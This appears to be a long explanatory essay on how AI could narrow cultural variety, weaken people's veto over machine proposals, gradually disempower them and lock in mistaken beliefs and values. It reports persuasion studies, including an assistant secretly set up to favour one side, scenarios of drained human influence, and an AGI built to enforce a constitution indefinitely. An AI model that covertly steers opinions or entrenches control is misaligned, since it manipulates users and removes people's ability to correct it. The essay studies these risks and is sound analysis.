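Now suppose a share *f* of each round is fresh work by people who did not copy, and that this work has the full original spread. If *V* is the variance, or the square of the spread, as a proportion of its original value, then

*V*(next) = *f* + 0.774(1 − *f*)*V*,

where 0.774 is the proportion of the variance that survives one round of copying. *V* settles at *f* / [1 − 0.774(1 − *f*)]. The table shows the resulting spread, which is the square root of *V*.

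| Share of fresh independent work in each round | Spread after five rounds | Spread in the long run |
|---|---|---|
| None | 53 percent | 0 |
| One hundredth | 54 percent | 21 percent |
| One tenth | 66 percent | 57 percent |
| Half | 90 percent | 90 percent |

These shares are invented, and real cultures may drop unusual ideas faster or more slowly. In this example, a little independent work prevents a total collapse, but keeping most of the variety takes a lot of independent work. Rare ideas decline more than the overall spread does. At the start, about one idea in 22 is more than two standard deviations from the middle. If only a tenth of the work is independent, such ideas become ten times rarer, because none of the copies include them.

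An experiment with stories found a similar difference between machines working alone and machines working with people. In *The Dynamics of Collective Creativity in Human-AI Hybrid Societies* (2025), networks of people, AI systems, or both produced stories over repeated rounds. The AI-only stories were the most varied at first but became more alike. Stories from the mixed networks started out less varied but ended up the most varied. AI seemed to add variety as long as people contributed too. But the people in this experiment had presumably learned to tell stories mostly from other people, which may not be true of later generations.

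### When machines add variety

Inventive machines could also produce new work. The Go program AlphaGo Zero learned without human examples, by playing 4.9 million games against itself in three days. Its predecessor, AlphaGo, surprised the champion Lee Sedol in 2016 with a move that, by the program's estimate, a person had a 1 in 10,000 chance of making. The new moves that Shin and colleagues found in professional games may not all have come from such programs, because Brinkmann and colleagues report that players also started to make moves unlike both earlier human moves and AlphaGo's new ones.

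Winning a game of Go can show that a strange move was good, but there is no similar proof for a strange poem. Even a useful idea from a machine may not last. *Human–Machine Cultural Evolution*, from the Max Planck Institute for Human Development, describes an experiment in which people imitated an AI system's unintuitive but better solution, but later learners did not adopt it. *Experimental Evidence for the Propagation and Preservation of Machine Discoveries* (Brinkmann, 2025) found that people can preserve machine-discovered strategies under certain conditions, including that the strategies are easy to learn and pass on.

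Ghafouri argues that uniformity can lead to new ideas because standard forms are easier to combine. If AI tools lead architects everywhere to design in a similar style, an architect in Seoul can more easily use a support system from a design made in Berlin. Variety would fall at first, then recover as people combined ideas from fields that used to be hard to connect. Ghafouri cites the printing press as a precedent, since it gave scientists a shared foundation to build on. But the recovery is a theoretical prediction, and it depends on people treating what AI gives them as raw material instead of accepting it as finished.

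People might also turn to work that machines don't offer. Brinkmann and colleagues suggest that competition could lead people and machines to specialise in different niches. If most AI-made songs sounded alike, a singer who sounded different might attract an audience. But listeners would have to notice that the other songs were alike, and recommender systems would have to include hers.

### Keeping machine output varied

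Asking models to be more original makes their answers somewhat more varied. Wenger and Kenett told them to be as novel and bold as possible and promised $200 for the highest score. The average distance between the models' answers on the everyday-object test rose from 0.46 to 0.58, closing about two fifths of the gap with people. Even telling the models to be bland and unoriginal raised it slightly, to 0.49. Perhaps any unusual instruction moves them away from their default answers. Dolan reports that making the models' word choices more random produced nonsense.

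Another method is to give a model different characters to play. *Diverse AI Personas Can Mitigate the Homogenization Effect in Human-AI Collaborative Ideation* (2025) extends Doshi and Hauser's experiment by using 300 story plots from ten varied AI personas. It concludes that stories may become more alike because everyone gets the AI in the same form, and that developers can build in variety. But Sourati and colleagues warn that personas can be caricatures. When researchers asked a model for a visually impaired person's thoughts on immigration, it began by mentioning that it might not be able to see the US–Mexican border. Ten such characters would make the text more varied without representing ten real points of view.

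Developers can also change how they train models. Sourati and colleagues describe methods that teach a model several good answers to the same question, or give extra weight to good answers that are rare. Peter and colleagues found that ClimateGPT, a model specialised in climate questions, kept more of the original range of solutions than general models did, though it still distorted how often some topics came up. Having general models brainstorm before answering brought back a few neglected topics but made others, such as clean transport, less common.

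Writers can keep more variety by doing some of the thinking themselves. *Designing human and generative AI collaboration* (2024) reports that stories did not become significantly more similar in genre when people still helped brainstorm and outline them. But genre is a crude measure, since two detective stories can have very different plots.

### Where convergence is most likely

College essays and Go show that AI's effect on variety depends heavily on the circumstances. An applicant can leave both the thinking and the writing to AI, and won't find out whether thousands of others made the same point. A Go professional has to play tournaments unaided and soon learns whether an unusual move works. Much everyday writing, such as advertising copy and school essays, seems closer to the college essay than to Go.

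Using AI from several companies may not add much variety if their models give similar answers, as those tested by Wenger and Kenett did. That would probably require companies to train their models on different material or for different purposes. How far culture would converge is still uncertain because existing studies cover only a few fixed combinations of AI systems, tasks and users, as *Dynamics of Collective Diversity in Human-AI Co-Creation for Creative Tasks* (2026) points out.

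If machines can only produce derivative work, fresh work has to come from people, and the number of people who write without AI would overstate how much of it there is. Someone who learned to tell stories from a chatbot may write alone and still produce much the same story as everyone else. Some students' ideas were still unusually similar 30 days after they stopped using ChatGPT, which may be an early, weak sign of this. If machines are inventive, they could keep a culture varied even if people contributed little. But people would still have to recognise the value of strange new ideas that no game or experiment can test, or machines would end up choosing what lasts as well as creating it.

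## Could people still steer if machines proposed every option?

People who no longer had ideas of their own might still stay in charge if they could reject anything a machine proposed. A town council, for example, could let an AI system draft every plan and vote down any it disliked. But in a formal model of voting, the power to say no is worth much less to people who can't come up with an alternative. A broader argument, that people could slowly lose influence over whole societies, is theoretical and disputed. The best measurements cover only how far AI systems can sway the opinions people would rely on when they vote.

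### What a veto is worth

*Political Resource Allocation, Controlled Agendas, and the Status Quo* (Romer and Rosenthal, 1978) models a vote in which one side makes a proposal and voters can only accept or reject it. If they reject it, a fallback takes effect, usually the existing policy. Voters accept anything they like at least as much as the fallback, so the proposer can choose its favourite among the proposals that would pass.

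Suppose the residents of a town agree on how much to spend on roads, but someone else proposes the budget, and a fallback budget applies if they reject it. If the fallback is £3 million too high, they will accept any proposal within £3 million of the amount they want, so a proposer who wants deep cuts can get a budget £3 million below that amount. If the fallback is £1 million too high, they will accept only proposals within £1 million, and the same proposer has to settle for a budget £1 million below what they want.

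Romer and Rosenthal were not writing about AI, and nobody has tested whether their model extends to it. An AI system might draft a town's budget with deep cuts, perhaps because of how its developer trained it. If residents could write a rough budget of their own that was £1 million off what they wanted, they could reject the draft and fall back on that. If nobody in the town knew how to write one, rejecting the draft might leave last year's budget in force, which by now is £3 million more than they want. Residents would have the same vote in both cases, but the range of budgets they would accept would be three times as wide in the second.

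Being able to write a budget protects residents even if they never write one. The AI's draft could be better every year, and residents could approve it every year, but they would still reject a draft worse than the one they could have written. Handing over the drafting (offloading) therefore doesn't weaken their veto, but losing the ability to do it (deskilling) does.

Roads wear out and prices rise, so a budget that residents were once happy with suits the town less well each year. Losing the ability would matter less if they could always keep that budget.

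The proposer in Romer and Rosenthal's model is powerful because voters can't amend the proposal. If they could, someone would propose the median voter's preferred budget and win. A proposer who likes the existing policy can also prevent a vote by proposing nothing. A town could solve both problems by letting any resident propose or amend a budget, but this wouldn't help if residents couldn't think of proposals or amendments.

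The order of votes can steer people even when they know all the options. Suppose three councillors are choosing between a library, a pool and a park. Ana ranks them in that order, Ben prefers the pool, then the park, then the library, and Cara prefers the park, then the library, then the pool. Two of the three prefer the library to the pool, two prefer the pool to the park, and two prefer the park to the library. If they vote on two options first and then put the winner against the third, the third always wins. Whoever sets the order can therefore choose the result. *A Model of Agenda Influence on Committee Decisions* (1978) concluded that controlling the agenda can sometimes be enough to determine a group's decision, although it was not yet clear how widely this applied.

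Inventive machines could weaken the veto in another way. Suppose an AI system discovers a cheaper road surface that is worth as much to residents as moving the budget £2 million closer to what they want. If the AI offers it only as part of its own budget, residents with a fallback of 1 will accept any budget from −3 to 3. They would be no worse off than if they refused, but would have less say over what the town spends.

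### More than one proposer

Residents could ask several AI systems for proposals and choose the best. The table shows the resulting budget if each system has accurate information about residents' preferences and proposes whatever would bring the final budget closest to its own aim.

| Aims of the proposers | Result with a fallback of 3 | Result with a fallback of 1 |
|---|---|---|
| One, aiming for −5 | −3 | −1 |
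| Two, aiming for −5 and −4 | −3 | −1 |
| Two, aiming for −5 and −2 | −2 | −1 |
| Two, aiming for −5 and 5 | 0 | 0 |

Competition helps most when the proposers have opposite aims. If one offers −3, the other can win with 2.9, the first can then win with −2.8, and so on until they reach 0. Two systems that both aim for deep cuts have no reason to compete this way, because each would move the result further from its own aim.

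A company that cared only about having its proposal chosen would move that proposal towards 0 whatever its rivals wanted, so commercial competition could help where customers know what they want. But if different companies' systems tend to propose similar budgets, just as the models Wenger and Kenett tested gave similar answers, consulting five of them may be little better than consulting one.

### How influence could drain away

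Voting is only one way people influence society. Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) argue in *Gradual Disempowerment* that people could lose most of the others too. Gradual disempowerment is the slow loss of human influence over society as machines take over people's roles in it, without any sudden seizure of power. The researchers draw on history and economics, but do not measure how far this process has gone.

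It starts from the idea that economies, cultures and states serve people partly because they depend on people's participation. People steer these systems deliberately when they vote or boycott a company. They also have influence simply because little gets done without their work and thought, which is easy to overlook because it has always been true.

In the United States, about 60 percent of national income goes to workers, and consumer spending is about 70 percent of the economy. Companies make what people want largely because people earn money to spend. If AI did most of the work, less of that money would reach households unless governments redistributed it. A company that kept people in charge might also lose to a faster rival that did not. People could still grow richer through investments or government payments while having less say in what the economy produced. In the worst case, AI-run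 businesses would outbid people for land and energy.

The argument about culture is that AI systems could keep spreading harmful beliefs however much those beliefs hurt the people who held them. Such beliefs have always needed people to pass them on, and a community ruined by its beliefs can't do that for long. AI systems could also refine harmful beliefs faster than people learned to resist them.

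States need citizens to pay taxes, staff offices and serve as soldiers and police. Governments that live on oil revenue tend to be less responsive to their citizens, and a government that lived on taxes from AI companies might go the same way. Soldiers can refuse to fire on a crowd, but an automated army might not refuse. Elections could continue, with politicians asking AI systems which laws to pass, how to write them and what the existing laws mean. Those politicians would be in much the same position as the town council.

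Kulveit and colleagues argue that the economy, the state and culture can damage as well as correct one another, so a healthy state may not rescue a failing economy, nor a healthy culture a failing state. The tobacco industry, for example, used its money for decades to shape both laws and public attitudes, and companies that profit from replacing people could do the same.

A remedy can also move the problem elsewhere. If a government supports everyone who has lost work to AI, those people depend for their income on a government that no longer depends on their taxes. If it protects people from harmful AI-made culture, it gains power over what they read, and so over the beliefs they would use to judge the government.

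Kulveit and colleagues suggest measuring how many major business decisions AI systems make, requiring human oversight of critical decisions, and developing AI delegates that represent people's interests. They expect limits on AI to be mostly stopgaps, because countries and companies that ignored the limits would gain an advantage. They say nobody has a concrete, plausible plan for stopping the process.

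People could lose influence in this way even if they still had plenty of ideas, because the argument depends on whether anyone needs their work. If they also lost the ability to think independently, they would find it harder to object. *Policy myopia as a mechanism of gradual disempowerment in Post-AGI governance* (2026) describes how this could happen. Institutions would treat human deliberation as slow and expensive and hand more of it to machines, and people would lose practice until they could no longer contest the decisions. *Individual Disempowerment through an Advice Channel* (2026) formally models a smaller case, in which one person loses control to an adviser with a different goal. Neither paper shows that people are already losing control in these ways.

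### Would people let it happen?

In *Why do we need social singularity?*, Jedlička (2026) objects that scenarios like this one treat people as onlookers. Kulveit and colleagues describe many ways the loss of influence could reinforce itself, but according to Jedlička they leave out reactions that would slow it. English textile workers, for example, smashed machines in 1811 and 1812, and the Writers Guild of America demanded rules on the use of AI in 2023. Many of the workers now at risk are highly skilled, so they may be better at organising than the textile workers were.

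Jedlička also doubts that the same thing would happen everywhere. The European Union protects workers more strongly than the United States does, and China's government keeps tighter control over how companies deploy AI. Some people may become attached to AI systems and defend them, while others rebel against being told what to do, and the two groups could come into open conflict. If many people believed a prediction of disempowerment, they might even act to prevent it. Jedlička uses the term "social singularity" for the point at which expectations about advanced AI disrupt society enough to change how AI develops.

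These objections make a smooth and uniform decline less likely, but they don't rule out disempowerment. Jedlička accepts that some paths may still lead to it, and that societies which escaped earlier technological traps may not escape the next one. The historical examples are analogies, and the machine-breakers had little lasting success.

Kulveit and colleagues do not appear to have published a reply, but their paper contains part of one. Strikes work because employers need workers, and uprisings succeed partly because soldiers may refuse to suppress them. Both would be less effective if machines did the work and the policing. Resistance would therefore work best early on, when people might not yet see much reason to resist.

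A movement also needs ideas. The writers had to work out which rules to ask for and answer the studios' objections. People who knew only that they disliked what AI was doing could reject proposals, as residents can reject a budget, but they couldn't write their own.

### When the proposer also influences the judge

The residents in the voting model know what they want and how close each proposal comes to it. If an AI system could change what they want, it could get them to approve proposals they would otherwise reject. Suppose it persuades them to want to spend £2 million less, so their ideal moves from 0 to −2. A fallback of 3 is now five points from their ideal, so they will accept anything from −7 to 3, including the −5 that the system wanted.

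Early evidence that AI can shift opinions came from a much weaker model than today's. In *Co-Writing with Opinionated Language Models Affects Users' Views* (2023), Jakesch and colleagues asked 1,506 people in the United States to write a short post on whether social media is good for society. Some wrote alone, while others used a GPT-3-based assistant that suggested how to continue their sentences and was secretly set up to favour one side. People whose assistant favoured social media were about twice as likely as those writing alone to argue that it is good. In a survey afterwards, 45 percent of them said it was good for society, against 35 percent of those who wrote alone.

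On average, people with an assistant wrote 63 percent of their sentences entirely themselves and took only about 12 percent entirely from the assistant. Most thought its suggestions were balanced and reasonable. Their writing is a clear case of what Barandiaran and Pérez-Verdugo call midtended work.

More recent systems are far more persuasive when told to persuade. Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026), in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, arranged 18,978 text conversations with 6,923 people. In one experiment, AI systems moved people's agreement with a political position by about 13 points on a 100-point scale, while elite debaters, including four world champions, moved it by about 8. The debaters had chosen the topics, spent an average of eight paid hours researching them and could win bonuses. Coaching the debaters with the same AI narrowed the gap but did not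 close it.

The AI's advantage seems to come from how much it can say. It wrote nearly 300 words per reply almost instantly, while debaters took about a minute and a half to write 54. When the researchers limited the AI to human speed and length, it did no better than the coached debaters. The number of factual claims in a conversation predicted how persuasive it was, whether or not the claims were accurate, and people mostly couldn't tell when claims were false. The AI's lead over human persuaders was slightly smaller among people who knew more about the issue (5.4 points) than among those who knew less (7.0).

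When Hackenburg and colleagues contacted participants again five to ten months later, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9. One paid conversation therefore has a small lasting effect. But people who consult AI systems every day might hear the same view hundreds of times, and no experiment has tested what that would do.

If both sides in a dispute have equally persuasive AI, the effects may cancel out, as those of opposing proposers do in the voting model. The companies that supply the AI would still have an advantage, because they can decide which positions their systems argue for.

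*Reclaiming Constitutional Authority of Algorithmic Power* (2025) argues that people don't lose their agency just because something influences them, and that changing the source of influence doesn't by itself threaten that agency. People have always taken opinions from newspapers, priests and friends, so it's fair to object to treating every change of mind as a loss of control. But a reader who distrusts one newspaper can buy another with different owners and views, and switching AI systems helps less if they largely agree.

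### Handing over the decision

Some people ask AI to decide for them even when it makes no attempt to persuade them. *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) examined 1.5 million conversations with the chatbot Claude from one week in December 2025. Two of the four authors work at Anthropic, which makes Claude, and the other two also worked on *Gradual Disempowerment*. The team looked for conversations that could lead users to believe something false, adopt a moral judgement that was not really theirs, or act against their own values.

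Each of these risks appeared in severe form in fewer than one conversation in a thousand. Moderate or severe cases appeared in about 8 percent of conversations about relationships and lifestyle, but in less than 1 percent of those about software. Some users asked Claude who was right in a quarrel and accepted its verdict. Others asked for messages to send to a partner and appeared to send them word for word. A few later regretted it and said things like "it wasn't me".

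Users rated these risky conversations higher than average. Even users who had apparently come to believe something false gave higher ratings than average, which suggests that they had not noticed. Denton and colleagues' concern about training AI systems on users' immediate satisfaction therefore applies here too. Among conversations that users chose to rate, the risky kind became more common between late 2024 and late 2025, but this could reflect a change in who gave ratings.

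The figures are rough because Claude itself classified the conversations, and its ratings were usually close to those of human reviewers but sometimes wrong. The researchers saw each conversation separately, so they rarely knew what people did next. The study also covers private life much better than public decisions, so it can't show whether a council that relied on AI would stop judging what it approved.

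### When following a better judge makes sense

Sharma and colleagues do not treat deference as harmful in itself, and two philosophers explain why it can be reasonable. In *The Morality of Freedom* (1986), Joseph Raz argues that an authority is normally legitimate if people would better follow the reasons that apply to them by obeying it than by weighing those reasons themselves. Its instruction should then replace their own assessment. In *Epistemic Authority* (2012), Linda Zagzebski similarly argues that it is rational to believe what an authority believes if you conscientiously judge that doing so is more likely to lead you to the truth than working it out yourself.

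Suppose an AI system answers 90 percent of yes-or-no medical questions correctly, a doctor answers 70 percent correctly, and their mistakes are unrelated. They will disagree on about 34 questions in every 100, and the AI will be right on 27 of those. The doctor will get 90 right if she always follows the AI, and 70 if she overrules it whenever they disagree. She can do better than the AI only if she can pick out enough of the other seven disagreements, where she is right.

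People can therefore defer without having stopped thinking, but they still need to choose whom to follow. Raz's test is whether they would in fact do better by deferring, which they could get wrong, while Zagzebski's depends on their own judgement of whether they would. If they took that judgement from the machine as well, they would be trusting it on its own recommendation.

Someone who knows nothing about medicine can still compare two systems' track records by honestly marking their answers against a key. Suppose one system is right 90 percent of the time and the other 80 percent, and both answer the same 100 questions. If their mistakes are unrelated, the better one will get the higher score about 97 percent of the time. Comparing the systems' arguments would be much less reliable, because people in Hackenburg and colleagues' experiments were poor at recognising false claims.

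But someone has to supply the correct answers against which the machines are tested. In medicine, those answers might come from what happened to the patients, provided that someone independent of the machines decided which outcomes to count. A machine's good record on familiar diseases is also weak evidence that its advice on a new one is right. To judge that advice, a doctor would have to think of ways it could be wrong, and she may have lost that ability.

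Track records help least with choices about what people should value. No record shows which AI system is most often right about whether a town should spend its money on roads or a library. Residents could look for the system that best predicts what they would decide after careful thought, but some of them would have to do that thinking without the system's help to check its predictions. Raz also makes an exception for matters in which deciding for oneself is more important than deciding correctly. If setting the town's priorities is such a matter, a more accurate adviser would not have authority over the residents even if they could identify it.

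## Could mistaken beliefs and values become permanent?

Societies can correct serious mistakes if somebody notices them and thinks of an alternative, though some corrections have taken centuries. *Lock-in* is a state in which a set of beliefs, values or institutions has become dominant and is very hard to change. It might become more likely if people and machines kept confirming one another's mistakes and few people could still think of an objection. A formal model shows how this could happen to a factual belief, and a study of real conversations offers weak evidence of an early stage. No measurement can settle whether a society's values are mistaken, so claims about values rest on history and philosophical argument.

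### Counting the same evidence twice

Suppose a doctor tells a chatbot that a heart drug fails in about 12 percent of her patients, and the developer trains the next version on conversations like this one. When she asks the new version about the drug, it answers 12 percent. She takes this as independent confirmation and sounds more certain in her next conversation. The version after that learns to state the figure with more certainty too, even though nobody has examined another patient.

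*The Lock-in Hypothesis* (Qiu, He and colleagues, 2025) presents a formal model of this loop. Its *N* members, one AI system and *N* − 1 people, all estimate the same number. Each person repeatedly measures the number, with random error, and keeps a private average of the measurements. She also has a combined belief, which combines this average with whatever the AI last told her. The AI pools everyone's combined beliefs and tells everyone the result.

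Every belief has a level of confidence, roughly the number of measurements it seems to rest on. Trust is the share of that number that a listener accepts. The AI's trust in each person is λ₁, and each person's trust in the AI is λ₂. Someone whose trust in the AI is 0.1 treats an answer that seems to rest on 1,000 measurements as if it rested on 100.

The model has a sharp threshold at

(*N* − 1)λ₁λ₂ = 1.

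At or below the threshold, everyone's combined belief eventually reaches the truth. Above it, everyone grows more and more confident in a wrong answer. With 100 doctors and one AI system, *N* is 101. If trust is 0.09 in both directions, the left side is 100 × 0.09 × 0.09 = 0.81, and beliefs reach the truth. If trust is 0.11, the left side is 1.21, and beliefs settle on a wrong answer.

One round of measurements shows why. Each doctor's new measurement counts as 1 in her own belief. At a trust of 0.09, the AI takes in 0.09 from each of the 100 doctors, which makes 9, and each doctor takes back 0.09 of that, or 0.81. The round now has a total weight of 1.81 in her belief. Because she and the AI both treat the extra 0.81 as new evidence, the next exchange raises the total to 1 + 0.81 × 1.81, or about 2.5. The table continues the calculation, leaving out any measurements the AI makes itself.

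| Exchanges since the measurements | Their weight at a trust of 0.09 | Their weight at a trust of 0.11 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 1.8 | 2.2 |
| 5 | 3.8 | 10 |
| 10 | 4.7 | 34 |
| 50 | 5.3 | 79,000 |

At the lower level of trust, old measurements never count for more than about five times as much as new ones, so random errors average out as measurements accumulate. At the higher level, the weight of old measurements keeps growing relative to newer ones. Measurements from the first ten exchanges end up with about 85 percent of the total weight, however many exchanges follow, so later evidence can never outweigh their random errors.

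The main theorem seems to contain a notation error. As printed, it means that people's private averages fail to reach the truth, but an average of more and more independent measurements always reaches it. The proof in the appendix is about the combined belief, so the theorem must be too. The doctors in this model therefore have the right answer in their own notes, but they give it almost no weight because the shared answer seems to rest on far more evidence.

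The theorem also doesn't determine how large the error will be. In the example with a trust of 0.11, the doctors' random errors largely cancel out, and the shared answer is typically wrong by only about 3 percent of the usual error in a single measurement. The loop would do more harm if the early errors were all in the same direction, for instance if the first doctors to use the AI all worked in hospitals with unusually old patients. Evidence from other hospitals would then arrive too late to change the shared answer much.

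Large groups could cross the threshold with very little trust. With a million users, trust above one thousandth in each direction would be enough. But Qiu and colleagues point out that people tend to trust each member of a group less as the group grows, and an AI system might do the same. If its trust in each of 100 doctors were one hundredth, beliefs would reach the truth unless the doctors trusted the AI more than their own measurements.

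### Simulations and real conversations

Qiu and colleagues also simulated the loop with opinions instead of numbers. GPT-4.1-Nano, a small language model, played both 100 people with opinions from a Reddit forum and an authority that summarised their opinions and sent them the summary. One of the four topics was whether people would remember the US Supreme Court judge Ruth Bader Ginsburg as having failed her own ideals by not retiring after her second cancer diagnosis. Opinions on this began on both sides, averaging near 0.5 on a scale from 0 to 1. After 200 rounds, nearly all were close to 0.9. On all four topics, opinions gathered near one end of the scale.

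The instructions may have caused some of this. They described the authority as an expert, told the simulated people not to call the issue complex, and required them to take a clear side. The simulated people also received no new facts. Real people can stay undecided, and they sometimes hear news that contradicts what an authority has told them.

For evidence from real people, the researchers used WildChat, a collection of about 838,000 conversations that 167,062 people had with ChatGPT models over a year. They extracted the concepts people mentioned, arranged them in a tree with related concepts close together, and measured how widely people's messages ranged across it. They focused on the 2.5 percent of concepts most closely connected with morality, politics or religion.

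Over the year, the range of these concepts narrowed among people using GPT-4 but widened among people using GPT-3.5. The researchers also looked for sudden changes in the trend when the site switched to a newer version of a model, because most other influences would change gradually. On their main measure, the trend turned downwards at all three switches they could study. On other measures, the finding held up well for two of the switches but not for the third.

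They then followed the most active 1 percent of users, controlling for language, conversation length and other factors. All six measures of variety fell after version changes, but only two of the falls, of 0.106 and 0.101 per version change, were statistically significant. The units appear to be standard deviations, which would make the effects small. Another measure fell by only 0.001.

A new version differs from the old one in many ways besides having learned from more recent users, and people may use it for different tasks. Qiu and colleagues call their evidence preliminary and say they are not certain why variety dropped. People can also discuss a narrower range of ideas without believing anything false. AI companies could run a better test by randomly assigning users to different versions and tracking their beliefs over time. Outside researchers could do something similar with a browser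 extension that alters a chatbot's answers.

### Breaking the loop

More observation would not be enough by itself. The doctors in the model never stop making measurements, yet above the threshold they still settle on a wrong answer. Someone has to compare the shared answer with evidence it has not influenced, such as the private averages, and take the difference seriously even when everybody else seems to have far more evidence than she does. A doctor used to defending her own ideas would be more likely to do this than one who had always accepted the machine's answer.

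If doctors also left the measuring to machines, they would have no averages of their own to consult. Machines inventive enough to run new trials could make up for this by adding new evidence, but derivative machines would only repeat what the doctors had already said.

AI systems could also learn to recognise their own output when people repeat it. If the system in the example removed from each doctor's report whatever it had previously told her, only her own measurements would remain, and the loop would stop. But in practice, people rarely say where their opinions came from. *Provenance-Aware Belief Updating in Human-AI Feedback Loops* (2026) describes training a model to change its belief when new evidence arrives but not when someone repeats the same evidence. In a simulation where the model's predictions shaped its later inputs, this training reduced the amplification. Comparisons with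 other training methods suggested that the model had not just learned to ignore all evidence.

People also have to test beliefs in ways that could prove them wrong. *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI* (2026) describes research showing that people tend to look for cases that fit what they already think. Suppose doctors believe that a gut bacterium blocks a heart drug only in old patients, when it does so in patients of any age. Every old patient they test will fit their belief, and they will discover their mistake only if they test a younger one. A chatbot that helps them find more old patients will make them more confident in their mistaken belief.

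Models may need similar checks. *Martingale Score* (2025) proposes a way to detect when a language model's reasoning mainly entrenches what it already believed. The method relies on the principle that a rational reasoner should not be able to predict which way further thinking will move its belief. If a model that starts out leaning towards "yes" nearly always ends up surer of "yes", its reasoning is flawed, and researchers can detect this without knowing the right answer.

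Giving minority views extra weight when training an AI system is harder to get right. In *How AI Aggregation Affects Knowledge*, Acemoglu and colleagues show that when people rely only lightly on the AI, the extra weight improves what everyone ends up believing only if the majority and minority groups are moderately separate. If the groups mix freely, the extra weight overcorrects. If they hardly mix, the AI amplifies the minority's errors because the majority's evidence can't correct them.

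### Dissent about values

An experiment can expose a mistaken belief about whether a drug works, but it can't show that a society treats its prisoners too harshly. Even after measuring how prisoners suffer and whether they offend again, people still have to argue about what a prisoner deserves, which requires at least two opposing views.

John Stuart Mill argued against silencing dissenters in the second chapter of *On Liberty* (1859). A dissenter may be right, and people who silence her are assuming that they can't be wrong. She may also be partly right, in which case the accepted opinion needs correcting even if it is mostly true. If she is completely wrong, people still benefit from answering her, because they have to remember why they hold the accepted opinion. Without that challenge, Mill thought, a true belief becomes a phrase that people repeat without understanding it or letting it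 affect how they live.

This last point matters even if machines always give people the right moral views. People who learned from a machine that slavery is wrong, and never had to argue about it, might not recognise a new form of slavery under another name. They might also be unable to answer a clever argument for it.

An AI system could argue the other side, and Mill would have welcomed this up to a point. He thought that if an important truth had no opponents, people should imagine some and give them the best possible arguments. But he also insisted on hearing arguments from people who actually believed them. Someone who asks an AI system for objections to a policy can ignore them more easily than the objections of a neighbour who believes the policy is ruining her life.

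Mill also argued that truth does not always defeat persecution, since authorities have often suppressed true opinions, sometimes for centuries. He thought the advantage of a truth was that people keep rediscovering it until one of them does so at a time when it can survive. Boden would call these rediscoveries psychologically creative, and if Mill is right, societies depend on them to recover from their mistakes. A society whose members no longer had ideas that were new even to themselves would have to rely on its machines to rediscover what it had suppressed.

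### Mistakes nobody has noticed

A society may need dissenters even if its members think it has already got the important things right. Williams (2015), in *The Possibility of an Ongoing Moral Catastrophe*, gives two reasons to doubt that they are right. The first is that nearly every earlier society did something that people now consider terrible, and many of those responsible sincerely thought they were behaving well. The Romans, for example, were proud of having abolished human sacrifice while they kept slaves and crucified people. It would be a remarkable coincidence if the present generation were the first to make no such mistakes.

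The second reason is that a society can be wrong in many ways. Suppose someone is 95 percent sure that her society is not making a terrible mistake about prisons, and equally sure about animals, global poverty and twelve other independent matters. The chance that it is avoiding a terrible mistake on all fifteen is 0.95 to the fifteenth power, or about 46 percent. She should therefore think it more likely than not that her society is making at least one terrible mistake, even though she can't say which.

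Answers to real moral questions are not fully independent, especially if people take them from the same source. If one AI system supplied all fifteen answers and its mistakes always came together, the chance of getting everything right could be as high as 95 percent. But in the remaining 5 percent of cases, society would be wrong about all fifteen and have no correct answer to make it doubt the others.

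Williams assumes that there are moral facts that societies can get wrong. Someone who denies this could still accept a weaker version of the argument, in which people would probably come to regret some of their practices if they knew more and thought about them for longer.

A society can't guard against every possible mistake separately, because the precautions conflict. For example, it might be fighting too many wars, or too few to rescue people from tyrants. Williams therefore recommends making intellectual progress faster, so that people find their mistakes sooner, and keeping society flexible enough to correct them. Progress also has to spread beyond experts. If a philosopher knows that it is wrong to kill self-aware animals, a biologist knows that dolphins are self-aware and an engineer knows how to make safer nets, dolphins will keep dying in nets until someone combines the three ideas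 and persuades the people who fish to switch.

Laws can make mistakes harder to correct. In 1861, the US Congress passed the Corwin Amendment, which would have stopped the federal government from abolishing slavery, even through a later amendment. Its supporters hoped to avoid a civil war. Too few states ratified it. Williams argues that even people who favoured slavery should have opposed the amendment, because they might have been wrong. He prefers laws that expire unless people who have lived under them vote to keep them.

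### Whether abolition depended on dissenters

The history of slavery is a useful test of how much dissent matters. Enslaved people resisted throughout, and in Haiti they overthrew slavery in a revolution that began in 1791. Among people with political power, opposition often began with people others found unbearable. In 1738, the Quaker Benjamin Lay stabbed a hollow book filled with red juice in front of other Quakers, some of them slaveholders, and they disowned him. Twenty years later, the Philadelphia Quakers agreed to discipline members who bought or sold slaves. Quakers then helped to organise the British campaign that led Parliament to ban the slave trade in 1807 and slavery in most of the empire in 1833.

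Historians disagree about whether slavery would have ended without such people. In *Capitalism and Slavery* (1944), Eric Williams argued that Britain turned against it largely because Caribbean plantations were becoming less valuable to the British economy. Seymour Drescher replied in *Econocide* (1977) that the slave trade was still highly valuable when Britain banned it. In *Moral Capital* (2006), Christopher Leslie Brown traced the British campaign to particular circumstances, including the political crisis over American independence, and argued that it was far from inevitable. The philosopher William MacAskill goes further, arguing in *What We Owe the Future* (2022) that widespread slavery could have lasted until today.

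Drescher's evidence makes it hard to believe that economic decline alone ended the British slave trade. Industrialisation might still have ended slavery eventually in some other way, but we can't rerun history to find out. If industrialisation would have ended it, a society without dissenters might still correct some of its worst mistakes, but later. If Brown and MacAskill are right, some corrections may happen only because particular people think of an objection and persist with it.

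### How advanced AI could make values last

Dissenters have always benefited from the fact that even the most powerful rulers die and their successors want different things. In *AGI and Lock-in*, Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman (2022) argue that artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do more or less any mental work people can, could remove many of the usual causes of change. These include foreign intervention, ageing and death, and new technologies that favour new values. They define lock-in as an event that greatly reduces uncertainty about how a feature of society will turn out.

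Forethought's *Persistent Path-Dependence* (2025), also by MacAskill, summarises how this could work. Suppose one government dominates the world and wants its constitution to last indefinitely. It could build an AGI whose goal is to enforce that constitution, then put the AGI in control of the police and army. It could store copies of the AGI in many places so that no accident could destroy them all. As the working systems learned and changed, officials could reload the original AGI to check that those systems still had the same goals. The essay compares this to consulting the ghosts of the people who wrote the US Constitution, instead of relying on later judges to interpret it.

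Copying can make accidental changes very rare. Suppose each stored copy has a 1 percent chance of developing a particular error in a given year. If officials kept three independent copies and each year corrected any copy that disagreed with the other two, the error would appear in a majority of copies only about once in 3,400 years. A tradition that parents explain to their children has no comparable protection.

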